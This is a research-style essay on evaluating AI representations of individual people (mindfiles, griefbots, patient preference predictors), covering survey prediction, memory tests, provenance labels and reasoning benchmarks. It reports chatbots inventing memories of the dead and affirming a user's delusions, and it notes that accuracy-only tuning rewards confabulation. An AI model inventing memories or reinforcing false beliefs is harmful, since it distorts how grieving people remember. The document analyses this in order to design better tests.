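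In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, which let the researchers estimate the size of each part. Once the average answer is removed, noise accounts for 38.8 percent of the remaining variation, the general tendency for 6.4 percent, and the stable peculiarities, which are a person's many particular likes, dislikes and opinions, for 54.8 percent.

Language models recovered about a tenth of those peculiarities. In all four datasets, the average answer of the other participants predicted a person's answer more accurately than the language model with that person's data did, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The model's predictions did contain a little personal information, since they became almost worthless when the researchers assigned them to the wrong people.

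In the two comparisons available, fine-tuned models varied their answers more, as real people do, but recovered even less of the peculiarities. This seems to contradict the gain from fine-tuning in the Stanford study. That gain likely came from training the model on other people's answers to the same questions it then had to predict.

Results also depended heavily on the topic. The recovered peculiarities made up 13.4 percent of the variation for ten questions about which policies people support, but only 0.4 percent for 29 questions on other subjects. This is probably because the personal data contained much more information about politics than about the other subjects, though Ahn and colleagues caution that the model may also have failed to use the data it had. By comparison, people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent.

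This is a reason to record the baker's specific tastes and opinions. Personality tests won't reveal that she hates raisins, or that she distrusts her bank but not her insurer. If her family already knows some of the questions it will want to ask later, by far the best way to predict her answers is to ask her now and put them in the mindfile.

### Do the answers hang together as a person's do?

A representation could match many of a person's individual answers but not how those answers relate to each other. Psychologists check these relationships when they translate a questionnaire or give it to a new population. They first check whether the questions fall into the same groups, such as items about worrying in one group and items about tidiness in another. Then they check whether each question is as closely tied to its trait as in the original population. If it is not, the same total score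 can mean different things in the two populations.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) ran these checks on representations built with several open and commercial models. On one of the two questionnaires, Gemma 4 reproduced the expected five groups of personality questions whatever data it was given, while other models often matched only partly. No model passed the stricter check. More than half of the questions were linked to their traits with a different strength than in people, often a greater one, and these mismatches were most frequent for neuroticism and openness. On the other questionnaire, even the human answers did not sort cleanly into the five traits.

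A high neuroticism score from a representation does not mean quite the same as one from a person, and nobody should use it to infer, for example, whether a dead relative was depressed.

The kind of personal data mattered more than the amount. The model did nearly as well with only the information most relevant to personality as it did with everything, but it did poorly with demographics alone. As in the Stanford study, correlations across questions were consistently higher than correlations across people.

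Zhang and Ma also tried 16 classic experiments on errors of judgement, in which human participants had shown the usual biases. The representations reproduced between 5 and 11 of the effects, depending on the model. In one experiment, people see an arbitrary number before estimating how many African countries there are, which pulls their estimates towards it. Most models gave the correct answer, 54, whoever they were representing. In another experiment, about 45 percent of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own, because harm from acting feels worse than harm from doing nothing. In the five models with reported rates, between 0.2 and 9.4 percent of representations refused.

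The second example is troubling for anyone who would consult a representation about medical care. If a woman had refused treatments all her life for such reasons, her copy might accept them, so her mindfile should state her refusals explicitly.

### Testing one baker

All these studies average over hundreds or thousands of people, but a family is testing a representation of just one. With 100 test questions and a true accuracy of 73 percent, chance can move the score by about nine points either way. Narrowing that to three points takes more than 800 questions. A family can therefore tell a good representation from a useless one, but will struggle to tell whether recent changes improved it.

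A baseline that always gives the most common answer is easy to compute. The most common answers in the public 2022 General Social Survey matched 56.3 percent of the replies from Park and colleagues' participants, almost as many as the most common answers among the participants themselves. A builder can use published survey questions, look up the most common answer to each and count how often the baker gives it. The questions she answers differently are the informative ones and deserve a separate score.

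Another useful comparison is the same model given only her age, sex, region and politics. If that version does as well as the one with the full mindfile, the mindfile adds nothing on those questions.

For someone who has died, the builder can hold back some letters or recorded opinions and test the finished system on those. The person can't answer the same questions a second time, so the ceiling has to come from how consistently other people repeat their answers. The 79.5 percent in the Stanford survey is a reasonable substitute for opinion questions over a couple of weeks, but it is probably too high for behavior such as spending money or keeping promises.

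Predicted choices need a separate test, which can use decisions a living person has yet to make. Over the next few months, the baker will decide whether to replace her oven, whether to lend her nephew money and whether to go to a cousin's wedding. The builder can have the representation predict each decision beforehand, keep the predictions from her so that they don't influence her, and count at the end of the year how many were correct.

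## Testing memory

Memory should be easier to test than choices. The baker has not yet decided about her oven, but the winter the roof gave way is in the past, so an account of it is either true or false. Testing memory is still difficult because a language model with no record of an event can describe it as vividly as one that has read her letters.

### Four kinds of answer

When her son asks the representation about the past, its reply belongs to one of four kinds.

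| Kind | What happened | What the son hears |
|---|---|---|
| Stored fact | A letter describes the night the roof gave way | "We put buckets under every beam" |
| Correct inference | No record shows who ran the shop that week, but her letters show that her sister always stepped in, and she did | "My sister minded the shop" |
| Honest gap | The mindfile has nothing about the summer of 1975 | "I don't remember that summer" |
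| Confabulation | The mindfile has nothing about the summer of 1975, and she spent it at work | "We took you to the seaside" |

The model produced both the correct inference and the confabulation by writing what a woman like the baker would probably have done. It happened to be right about her sister and wrong about the seaside. The son can't tell which is which by listening, and even the correct inference misleads him a little if he takes it for something she recalled.

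An honest "I don't remember" can also hide a search error. If the mindfile contains a letter about 1975 and the search missed it, the answer does no harm, but the builder should repair the search. A tester therefore has to know what the mindfile contains as well as what happened in the person's life.

### Three sets of questions

No standard memory test for representations exists yet, but the four kinds of answer suggest what one should contain.

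One set of questions should cover facts in the mindfile, spread evenly over the periods of the baker's life: childhood, apprenticeship, early marriage, the years running the shop, and retirement. The builder should score each period separately, because her records probably cluster in her last decade, and a good total could hide the program's failure on almost every question about her thirties.

A second set of questions covers events that the builder knows about but has left out of the mindfile. An event leaves traces in several places, so the builder has to look for all of them. If the builder removes the baker's letter about a flood but leaves in her sister's reply, the program can read the answer there. The right answer and "I don't remember" are both acceptable, and only an invented answer is a failure. The builder can put the withheld material back after the test.

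The remaining questions concern events that never happened, such as a trip to Lisbon in 1983. The events should be plausible for her, since any model will deny an absurd one. Half the questions should be neutral ("Did you ever go to Lisbon?") and half should assume the event happened ("What did you like best about Lisbon?"). Relatives often ask the second kind, and sometimes they have misremembered. According to ScienceBlog, the philosopher Lucy Osler points out that a chatbot can build on a user's false belief as well as introduce one. Osler's example is a man whose AI companion affirmed and elaborated his delusions. In a much milder way, a model could reinforce a son's false belief that the family went to Lisbon.

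It also helps to ask about a few facts that are in the records but that the baker has long forgotten, such as the price of flour on that 1987 invoice. A correct answer to one of these questions counts against the program as a likeness of her.

The builder should then ask every question again the next day in different words. A fact that the program reads from a letter should stay the same, while an invented detail will often change. Consistent answers prove little, though, because a model may generate the same typical but false memory, such as a seaside holiday, every time.

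### Why one score is not enough

Suppose a builder asks two representations of the baker the same 100 questions. All the numbers here are invented. When a question is about an event that never happened, any answer that does not accept that it happened counts as right.

| Questions | Cautious program | Fluent program |
|---|---|---|
| 40 on facts in the mindfile | 34 right, 5 "I don't remember", 1 false | 38 right, 0 "I don't remember", 2 false |
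| 30 on events left out of the mindfile | 6 right, 22 "I don't remember", 2 false | 14 right, 1 "I don't remember", 15 false |
| 30 on events that never happened | 27 right, 3 false | 15 right, 15 false |
| Total | 67 right, 27 "I don't remember", 6 false | 67 right, 1 "I don't remember", 32 false |

Both programs score 67 percent, but talking to them would be very different. The cautious program claims to remember something 46 times, and 40 of those memories (87 percent) are true. The fluent one claims to remember 84 times, and 52 (62 percent) are true. The son would be unwise to repeat the fluent program's stories to his own children if he hasn't heard them before.

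Turchin's estimate that his sideload got 70 percent of facts right has the same weakness, because it doesn't separate blank answers from invented ones.

One remedy is to subtract something for every false memory. If $R$ is the number of right answers, $F$ the number of false memories, $N$ the number of questions and $c$ the penalty, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - cF}{N}$$

With a penalty of 1, the cautious program scores 0.61 and the fluent one 0.35. The penalty also determines when a program should guess. If the penalty is $c$, a program with a chance $p$ of being right gains $p - c(1-p)$ on average by answering and nothing by admitting a gap, so it should answer only if $p$ is greater than $c/(1+c)$. With no penalty it should always guess, so tuning a system for plain accuracy tunes it to confabulate. With a penalty of 3 it should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. A low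 penalty could suit a family that wants bedtime stories, but a family trying to find out whom she promised the house to would need a higher one.

Even so, I would report the false memories separately rather than rely on any single formula, and treat small samples with suspicion.

 A program that accepts none of 30 invented events may still accept up to about one in ten over the long run.

### Whose memory is the answer key

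The baker says the roof gave way in 1979, her sister is certain it was 1981, and the repair bill is dated 1980. People forget and fill the gaps with what they think must have happened, so two honest witnesses can disagree for decades. In *From Individual Memories to Oral History*, Bernstein, Nourkova and Loftus (2008) call memory highly susceptible to distortion and examine how one person's errors enter a people's shared history. Their earlier paper, *Biography becomes autobiography* (2004), examined whether making up a life for a fictional teenager leaves people more confident that its details happened to them.

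A builder needs two answer keys, one for what the documents show and one for what the person says. If she has told everyone for forty years that an event happened in 1979 but the documents show 1980, a faithful representation of her should say 1979, while an archive should record 1980. If the family disagrees about a question and no document exists, the question has no right answer and the builder should leave it out of the score.

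Her own memory also limits the score the program should aim for, as her consistency did for opinions. If she answers the 40 questions about stored facts twice, a month apart, she will probably miss some and contradict herself on others. A program that gets all 40 right would then record her life more accurately than she remembers it, but it would be less like her.

As with her mindfile, the baker should write down her answers before she sees the program's. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American experiment in which a chatbot introduced small errors into its conversations, and people ended up with more false memories and fewer correct ones. So the baker should be asked about Lisbon only in a neutral question among many others, and she should never read the program's account of the trip.

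### When nobody can correct the answer

The builder can still run most of this test after her death. Withheld letters supply some answers, and the records can rule out some events. For example, receipts might show that she was at the bakery throughout the week of the supposed trip. But in ordinary use nobody checks the representation's answers, and the son mostly asks about things he doesn't know.

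For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a simulation of a dead person for at least a month, and typically for about half a year. Twenty of them had lost a parent or grandparent. Seventeen used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, usually by describing the dead person to it. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

One participant, a woman of 29, showed the simulation of her grandmother an old photograph. It replied that the day had been very windy and that it had told her to wear her scarf, but she had wrapped the scarf round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman did not remember this. She wondered whether she had forgotten it, "or did the agent invent it?"

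Suppose a woman chooses some of her grandmother's stories to give to a program, and it responds to a photograph with a sentence about a scarf. Unless one of the stories mentioned the scarf, the sentence is a guess based on the photograph. The guess could be right by luck, and she has no way to check whether the scene took place. But a record of where the sentence came from would show her that it wasn't her grandmother's memory.

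Other participants described slower changes. A young woman felt that talking to the program had strengthened her vague memories of her grandmother. Another woman said she was gradually forgetting her father's stubborn and stern sides because she didn't want him to be like that. A man whose simulated uncle kept forgetting things attributed this to the uncle's age, so an error that a tester would mark as a failure made the program seem more lifelike.

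When a reply seemed unlike the dead person, users often corrected the program and carried on, but Li and Lan report that an answer contradicting established memories could break the illusion and make people step back. Better systems will make fewer mistakes that relatives can recognise. Relatives can't tell when a detail such as a scarf is invented, though, so they may lose these warnings while the system is still inventing memories.

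No one knows how common such episodes are. Li and Lan were studying how people remember, so they did not check the programs' statements against any records. They recruited participants on social media where people discuss digital mourning, which probably attracted those who like the technology. Their account of memories first growing stronger and later blurring with invented ones relies on what participants recalled in interviews.

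The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward offers a name and an explanation for what happened to the woman with the photograph. In "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion" (*Philosophy & Technology*, 3 November 2026), she argues that a program's misrepresentations can become part of a user's memory of the dead person and, at worst, replace it. According to SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026), Ward traces this to "boundary conflation". The program's replies come through the same interface in the same voice whether it is repeating the baker's words, extending her views or making something up.

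Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well. The familiar parts are correct, so you believe the unfamiliar ones, though you can't tell from the text which of those the biographer invented. A mourner is in a worse position than this reader because people overestimate how accurate language models are and tend to trust a source that responds to them, and because grief can impair judgement.

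Some users say they want only a feeling of closeness and don't care about information. Ward replies that they get information anyway. Unlike a photograph, a simulation produces new claims about the person, so a man who asks his simulated father about today's news comes away with a belief about what his father would have thought.

The argument is convincing about how distortion could occur, but we can't tell from it how often it does. Ward holds that the risk depends on how builders design the systems. The comparison is perhaps a little generous to photographs, because a family album of smiling faces shapes memory too. Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* describes an experiment in which 200 volunteers looked at 24 images and a few minutes later saw either the same ones or versions that AI had altered, animated or generated. Those who saw any AI version reported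 significantly more false memories. Kiriluk's model illustrates its replies with pictures of him in an imaginary garden, which people are unlikely to mistake for the past, but a generated picture of him at a real wedding would be riskier.

### Comfort from a short description

People who use these programs often say how real they seem, but *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason not to treat this as a test result.

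The University of Colorado Boulder team recruited 16 people aged 22 to 50 who had lost a relative or friend. Each filled in a short survey about the dead person's character and way of speaking. In a video call, they exchanged text messages with two versions of a chatbot, in random order, for about 20 minutes each. One version wrote as the dead person, and the other wrote about them in the third person. A researcher passed every message to GPT-4, lightly edited the reply and pasted it into the chat, which took 60 to 90 seconds per message.

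Most participants found the first-person version more immediate. One man of 30 said it "felt like I was actually talking with my grandpa". Participants cared whether a reply felt right, and Manning and colleagues found that word choice, tone and rhythm often mattered more than biographical detail. One participant gave up on his simulated stepfather because of a single greeting his real stepfather would never have used, although the program got his background right. Another accepted "mija", a Spanish endearment, from her simulated grandmother but was put off by other Spanish phrases. The programs sometimes invented facts, but this didn't seem to affect people's overall experience, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Would You Chat With an AI Ghost of a Deceased Loved One*. The University of Colorado Boulder reports that all 16 participants said they would use the technology again, though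 almost all worried about how it would affect grieving relatives.

These participants had supplied little more than a paragraph of description, so the program had almost no information about the dead. One participant was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered where it had come from. GPT-4 would probably produce the same question for any worried person. Another woman found the third-person version more like her grandmother because it talked at her without listening, a habit of her grandmother's that the researchers had not known about.

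A user's comfort is therefore not evidence of fidelity. If a 2023 model given only a paragraph can make a man feel that he is talking to his grandfather, the same feeling from a representation built from 4,000 pages doesn't show that the pages contributed anything. Comfort, like survey accuracy, needs to be compared with a baseline. The builder could let the baker's son talk to both the full version and one that has only a short description of his mother, without telling him which is which, and see whether he prefers the full one.

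The study has clear limits. It was small, each person had only one session, and the participants were already willing to try such a program. A researcher was also there to catch bad replies. The finding may weaken over months, once families have had time to compare stories.

People who have only imagined using a griefbot expect errors to bother them more. In *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, one participant said that an AI that differed greatly from their memories would seem ridiculous. The two findings are compatible because people object when a program contradicts what they remember. The Colorado participants often asked about things they had forgotten or never known, so in those cases they had no memory for an invented answer to contradict.

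If the son wants only to say what he never managed to say to his mother, hearing the right endearment may still matter more than hearing the right year. But if he also wants her memories from the program, the quality that comforts him becomes a problem, because it makes him less likely to check whether those memories are accurate.

### Families have always told stories

One reply is that people have always revised their memories of the dead. Relatives embellish stories, a dead father's temper seems milder as the years pass, and a child who hears a story often enough can come to remember being there. Ward accepts that memory is reconstructive, and that imagining a dead parent's reaction can change how we remember them. Pii Telakivi (2026) goes further and argues that chatbots can already be "quasi-social partners" in remembering, somewhat as relatives are.

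Doing without simulations also risks losing something. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* gives the example of a teenager who may in time forget how it felt to have her father love and guide her. A simulation with his jokes and advice might remind her. The paper also reports the philosopher Michael Cholbi's objection that photographs, videos and letters do this better, and that grieving always involves remembering selectively.

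The reply succeeds against anyone who demands that a representation never be wrong, since no relative meets that standard. It is a weaker defence of confabulation. The aunt may have embroidered her story about the roof, but she did stand under it one night with a bucket, whereas the program's story about the seaside isn't based on any real event. The family also knows that the aunt exaggerates, and can ask the uncle. The son can hear the representation's version at any hour, in the baker's own voice, and has no second witness to ask, so he may well pass it on as something his mother said. *The new reality of memory* raises the broader worry that AI could replace people's own agency in remembering and forgetting.

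But unlike the aunt, who can't tell which parts of her story she saw and which she heard later, the program can keep a list of its sources if its builder designs it to.

### Marking where a memory came from

The safest design generates no new statements. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* describes services such as HereAfter AI and StoryFile as only selecting the recording that best fits a question. The program can choose the wrong recording, but the words are the person's own. However, it can't answer questions about the developer's new offer, which is half of what the son wants.

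A representation that does generate answers can mark them. Before a reply reaches the son, a second model could pick out every claim about the past and search the mindfile for a passage that supports it. The screen would then show one of three things:

- a link to the source, such as her letter of 3 March 1980;
- the word "inferred", with the passages that suggest it;
- no claim at all, because the program found no support and said "I don't remember" instead.

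Under this scheme, the scarf would never have appeared as a memory. At most, the program could have said that the day in the photograph looked windy. The check can also fail, because the second model may accept a passage that doesn't support the claim, so the builder should test the finished system on the invented events and count how many it still accepts.

Li and Lan call for designs that mark invented memories, but nobody seems to have tested with mourners whether such labels prevent false memories. The Colorado study gives some indirect evidence about a weaker measure, a disclaimer at the start of the conversation. Its third-person version began by saying that it was only speaking about the dead person, but participants immediately started calling it "grandma" or "grandpa". An opening disclaimer probably loses its effect just as quickly, so the label has to appear next to each claim.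 Labels may also make the conversation feel less warm. The man who felt he was talking to his grandfather found it uncomfortable when the other version introduced itself as a representative. Putting the sources in a margin or transcript, where users can check them later, might be a fair compromise, especially if the program speaks aloud.

Instructing the program not to invent facts takes less work. In the Illinois system, that instruction produced something like the cautious program in the hypothetical example, which is probably the better of the two for a family that can't check its answers.

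The easiest precaution is for the son to write down what he remembers of his mother before he first talks to the representation, and to ask his aunt to do the same separately. If he is later unsure about a windy day, he can check whether either account mentions it. The builder should keep these accounts and the original mindfile where the program can't overwrite them, because a conversation can otherwise change the stored memory as well as the son's.

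A family choosing a commercial service can first try it on a living person. Researchers at King's College London tested several services on themselves by uploading their own videos, messages and voice notes and talking to the resulting doubles. A son, for example, could spend an evening building a double of himself, then ask it about a holiday he never took to see whether it invents a memory.

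## Testing reasoning, judgement and new ideas

A question about a person's past has an answer, even if nobody remembers it, but no record shows what the person would have done in a situation they never faced. A representation can also predict a decision correctly while misunderstanding the person's reasons. Suppose a baker never heard a developer's offer for her bakery, but would have turned it down because she had promised a neighbour the first chance to buy it. The representation might correctly predict that she would refuse, but only because it judges the price too low. If the developer raised the offer by 20 percent, the representation would wrongly predict that she would sell.

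A test of judgement therefore has to check her reasons as well as her conclusion. It can only check the reasons she would give, since people are often wrong about what moved them. New ideas are even harder to test. The representation might suggest selling to the neighbour and renting back the room with the ovens. She never thought of this, and no letter can show whether she might have.

### Ten questions for Daniel Dennett

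The best-known attempt to model one thinker used GPT-3, a language model from 2020. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned it on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, including whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett answered each question once and the model answered it four times, and the researchers did not pick out its best answers. Participants saw all five answers and tried to choose Dennett's, so random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

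Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked his own answer 51 percent of the time, although the researchers had predicted 80 percent. Readers of philosophy blogs were right 48 percent of the time, and ordinary participants did little better than guessing. On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's.

This result is easy to overstate. The experts chose Dennett's answer 51 percent of the time and divided their other choices among four machine answers, which drew about 12 percent each on average. It was also not a Turing test, because nobody could ask a follow-up question. Dennett thought most of the machine's answers were pretty good and would have endorsed a few, but he found others nonsensical or plainly wrong about his views.

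The score also doesn't show whether an expert chose an answer because its reasoning resembles Dennett's or because it contains his favourite terms. The paper uses the phrase "supernormal Dennett", after the exaggerated imitations that some animals prefer to the real thing. A model that exaggerates his manner could win votes without reasoning as he does.

The experiment used GPT-3, which is now obsolete. It is hard to repeat with a newer model because Dennett died in 2024 and his ten answers have been public long enough to have entered the training data of current models.

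A later paper, *Beyond Profile* (2025), describes CharacterBot, a model trained on the essays of the Chinese writer Lu Xun. One test question asks why the most effective critic of classical texts is someone who has read them, so the model has to supply only the reason. An ordinary Llama model answered that such people once revered the texts and then lost their passion. CharacterBot answered that they can spot the flaws, which is close to what Lu Xun wrote. But the researchers chose this example to show their model's strengths, and CharacterBot may have remembered the reason from the essays instead of working it out.

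### TwinVoice and its six abilities

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, October 2025) is a benchmark designed to separate reasoning from style. It divides the imitation of a person into six abilities. Three concern content: keeping the person's opinions, recalling facts and reasoning as the person does. The others are word choice, tone and sentence structure.

The test uses 2,000 replies from a Chinese microblogging site, 2,500 Telegram messages in several languages, and 1,187 lines spoken by characters in eight novels. A model reads some of a person's earlier replies and then a new message. In one version, it picks the real reply from four options. In another, it writes a reply, which GPT-5 judges. GPT-5 also labelled each item with the abilities needed to answer it.

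Claude Sonnet 4 picked the right reply 76.2 percent of the time and GPT-5 71.2 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The novels raised these averages, since both models scored about 90 percent on them. On the microblog, which has real people, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 53.9 percent and GPT-5 46.9 percent. Writing a reply was harder. GPT-5's own replies averaged 2.13 on a five-point scale of similarity to the real ones, where a 2 means a major failure in opinion, logic or style. Models did best on word choice and opinions and worst on tone and memory, with reasoning in between.

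Du and colleagues conclude that models remain considerably below the human baseline, but that baseline comes from only three annotators answering 50 of the microblog questions. The annotators averaged 64 percent, or 66 percent by majority vote. GPT-5 got 60 percent on the same questions, which is two or three fewer correct answers. The annotators did not know the people they were judging, and nobody measured how well humans do on the reasoning items in particular.

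The benchmark also tests little reasoning. A reply to a post seldom contains an argument, and a model can choose the right reply by its slang. The baker's son will want to know how his mother would have weighed a promise against money, and answering that takes at least a paragraph.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

Doctors have long relied on this kind of prediction when a patient cannot decide and has left no instructions. They ask a relative or other surrogate to choose as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgment. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) pooled 16 studies in which surrogates predicted a patient's answers to hypothetical scenarios. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 predictions, the surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They were no more accurate if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with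 them beforehand.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a language model on a patient's own emails, posts, medical records and interviews to help predict the patient's wishes. Annette Rid and David Wendler had earlier suggested predicting these wishes from surveys of people with similar demographics. The personalized model, known as P4, would in effect be an interactive representation built to answer one kind of question.

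By April 2026 the proposers had not completed and formally tested a detailed prototype, but two related systems do have scores.

| Who or what predicted | What they predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives and other surrogates | Treatment wishes in hypothetical scenarios | 68% |
| Statistical models trained on 1,811 Swiss survey participants | Whether someone would want resuscitation | Up to 70.6% |
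| GPT-4, tested on separate questions from the same exercise | Choices between hypothetical treatments | 69.9% |

The Swiss result comes from *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). Two critics of P4, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, helped develop its models. This result is more persuasive than the GPT-4 result because the models also beat the participants' own partners at the same question. But they were conventional statistical models, and even the one with only demographic data beat the partners, so the result provides little support for using a detailed portrait of one person. The GPT-4 result comes from a conference poster, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*. The poster compares GPT-4 with caregivers who are right 50 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4's advantage nearly disappears when it is compared with the pooled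 figure of 68 percent.

All these scores also need to be compared with the highest accuracy a predictor could reach, which is limited because people change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A predictor that is right 70 percent of the time may therefore be closer to that limit than it looks, but the two figures come from different studies, so dividing one by the other would not give a valid score.

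Some people work out what they want only when they face a concrete case. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained a program to make care decisions for them by going through five scenarios, and nine changed at least one of their stated preferences. One of them came to see resuscitation as a burden and cut the weights for pain and cost from 5 to 1 after the fourth scenario. Preferences about lifestyle stayed the same, but those about the goals of care and about pain and cost changed. A form that the baker filled in five years ago may therefore record an opinion she would have dropped after considering a concrete case.

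### Right answers on the wrong grounds

Critics of P4 focus mainly on the reasons behind its predictions. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) separates two requirements: the prediction should match what the patient would have chosen, and it should rest on the patient's own values. The paper argues that if the patient's records contain statements relevant to the decision, the family can read them and the model is unnecessary. If the records contain none, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training. Its prediction may still be correct, but only in the way a survey-based prediction can be, even though it will sound like the patient.

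Fine-tuning makes this worse because it discards the circumstances of a remark, such as that the baker made it as a joke, in anger, or in 1994. Marchegiani would instead use a retriever, which finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against a treatment. The family and doctors then weigh the statements.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply to earlier critics that knowing whether a patient wants treatment is useful even if nobody knows why. They add that a model can offer reasons for people to check, such as a 1990 email in which a man told a friend that he would never want to be kept alive like the friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. They also note that the relatives who supposedly understand the patient's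 reasons are wrong a third of the time.

The dilemma leaves out the many records that bear on a decision without stating it, and combining them takes inference. In the Stanford study of a thousand Americans, the interviews contained indirect clues to far more answers than the participants stated outright. Marchegiani's retriever would show a family such clues but leave them to draw the conclusion, which relatives do badly. Her objection is stronger against a model that gives an answer without its evidence. A system could show the dated passages first and its prediction underneath, so the family could discard the prediction if the passages didn't support it.

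Both sides also mistake the Stanford study's normalised accuracy for the share of answers it predicted correctly. Earp and colleagues report that share as about 85 percent. Marchegiani reports it as 84 percent and argues that fine-tuning would do worse than the Stanford method, which put the interview directly into the prompt. The actual share was about 69 percent, almost the same as relatives achieve, though on quite different questions.

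Starke and Jox worry that a fine-tuned model will fall back on whatever view was most common in its original training, and so attribute the majority's wishes to a patient whose own are unusual. Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical matter to settle by experiment. Survey evidence suggests that the problem is serious, because representations drifted towards the answers a model gives for anybody. Average accuracy can hide these errors about patients with unusual wishes, who most need someone to speak for them.

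Another difficulty is that nobody can check the prediction with an unconscious patient, and a patient who recovers may have changed. Earp and colleagues answer that this problem affects every method, including asking the family. The fair comparison is to give scenarios to people who can still decide and see whether the model or their relatives predict their choices better. Earp and colleagues concede that the strongest case for P4 would require it to be substantially more accurate than relatives.

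Even an accurate model might do harm. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the possibility that relatives and doctors would feel morally or legally bound to follow the model and lose the freedom to act on what they think is best for the patient. Earp and colleagues want the model to be one source among several, and hope it would ease the strain of deciding alone. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. A daughter may well find it harder to overrule a prediction in her mother's voice than to overrule a form.

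The model may be most useful before the patient loses capacity. Ballantyne and Style, two of the commentators whom Earp and colleagues answer, suggest letting the model draft an advance directive that the person then corrects. According to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the Singapore team is now developing a "patient co-pilot" that learns a person's priorities through scenarios. If a prediction is wrong, the baker can correct it in a minute, and her correction supplies the reason the model lacked.

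### Whose idea is it?

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tested whether a model can apply someone's way of thinking to a new problem. They collected 3,422 papers by 217 artificial intelligence researchers and extracted the background, motivation, approach and solution from each introduction. They gave the models a researcher's papers on earlier topics and tested whether they could work out how that researcher would tackle a later topic, typically about two years newer. Because the topic had changed, copying a favourite method would not be enough.

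A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, scored the results from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the researcher's premises, strategy, logic and vocabulary, and on how well they avoided approaches the researcher had criticised. The table gives GPT-5.1's average over these five scores.

| What GPT-5.1 read first | Average score |
|---|---|
| Another researcher's papers | 4.10 |
| Nothing | 4.18 |
| The researcher's earlier papers, on other topics | 4.22 |
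| The researcher's papers on the new topic | 4.40 |
| The reasoning the researcher actually published | 4.50 |

Giving the model the researcher's earlier work raised its score by 0.05, about a seventh of the gap between its score after reading nothing and its score after reading the answer. Papers on the new topic helped more, which suggests that the model was using the content of what it read and not the researcher's way of thinking.

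Three doctoral students also read 100 results for each method. When GPT-5.1 worked from earlier topics, they judged that it had successfully transferred the researcher's thinking in 2 percent of cases. In 51 percent, it had only imitated earlier research, for example by reusing a technique. With papers on the new topic, the success rate rose to 4 percent. The students agreed with one another only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but 2 percent is a poor score even allowing for plausible disagreement. Fine-tuning did not solve the problem either. When Gu and colleagues trained one model on all the researchers, its wording moved closer to theirs, but its scores for premises and logic fell.

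The introduction to a scientific paper is a tidied account of how someone reached an idea, and colleagues and reviewers have influenced it. A test that uses introductions is still much closer to testing real thinking than one that uses microblog replies.

A model can score low even when its ideas are ones the researcher could have had. Anyone who tackles a problem could take several approaches and publish only one, and if the model proposes another, a comparison with the published paper marks it wrong. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and take a good idea as evidence that the model reasons like this particular researcher. A strong model will often produce good ideas, and these could look like the work of any good researcher.

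Asking the target person doesn't fully solve this. Dennett could endorse an answer he would never have thought of, as Turchin did when his sideload explained his interest in transhumanism. Turchin also gave the sideload's tweets a near-zero rating, but he was rating how interesting they were, not how much they resembled his own. A tester can instead measure whether an idea is closer to this person's ideas than to other people's.

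### When the model knows more than the person

GPT-5.1 scored 4.18 without being given any of the researcher's writing, while Llama 3.1, a much smaller model, scored only 3.71 when given the researcher's published reasoning. The score must therefore measure a model's ability, or fluency, as well as its likeness to the researcher.

A representation has to reproduce the target person's reasoning, including the mistakes, which is difficult because the underlying model usually knows more than the person and reasons better on many problems. Suppose the developer offers the baker a choice between a sum now and a larger sum in instalments over ten years. She has always compared totals and ignored interest, so she takes the instalments. A model that works out the interest will advise the lump sum, which is better advice but not the choice she would make. The GPT-4 poster reports a similar problem.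 Real patients follow expected utility theory, the textbook rule of weighing each outcome by its probability, less closely than GPT-4's predictions did, even when the researchers had told the model to answer as a patient rather than as an assistant.

A program can often agree with a person just by answering correctly. Suppose that the baker works through 50 practical problems that have correct answers and gets 30 right. A program that solves all 50 agrees with her 60 percent of the time without containing any information about her. The builder should therefore look at the 20 she got wrong and count how often the representation makes the same mistake, not just any mistake.

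The builder also has to separate habits from one-off mistakes. If the baker ignores interest again a month later, that is how she thinks, and the representation should do it too. If she multiplied wrongly once, the representation should not copy the error, because that would present a single mistake as a habit.

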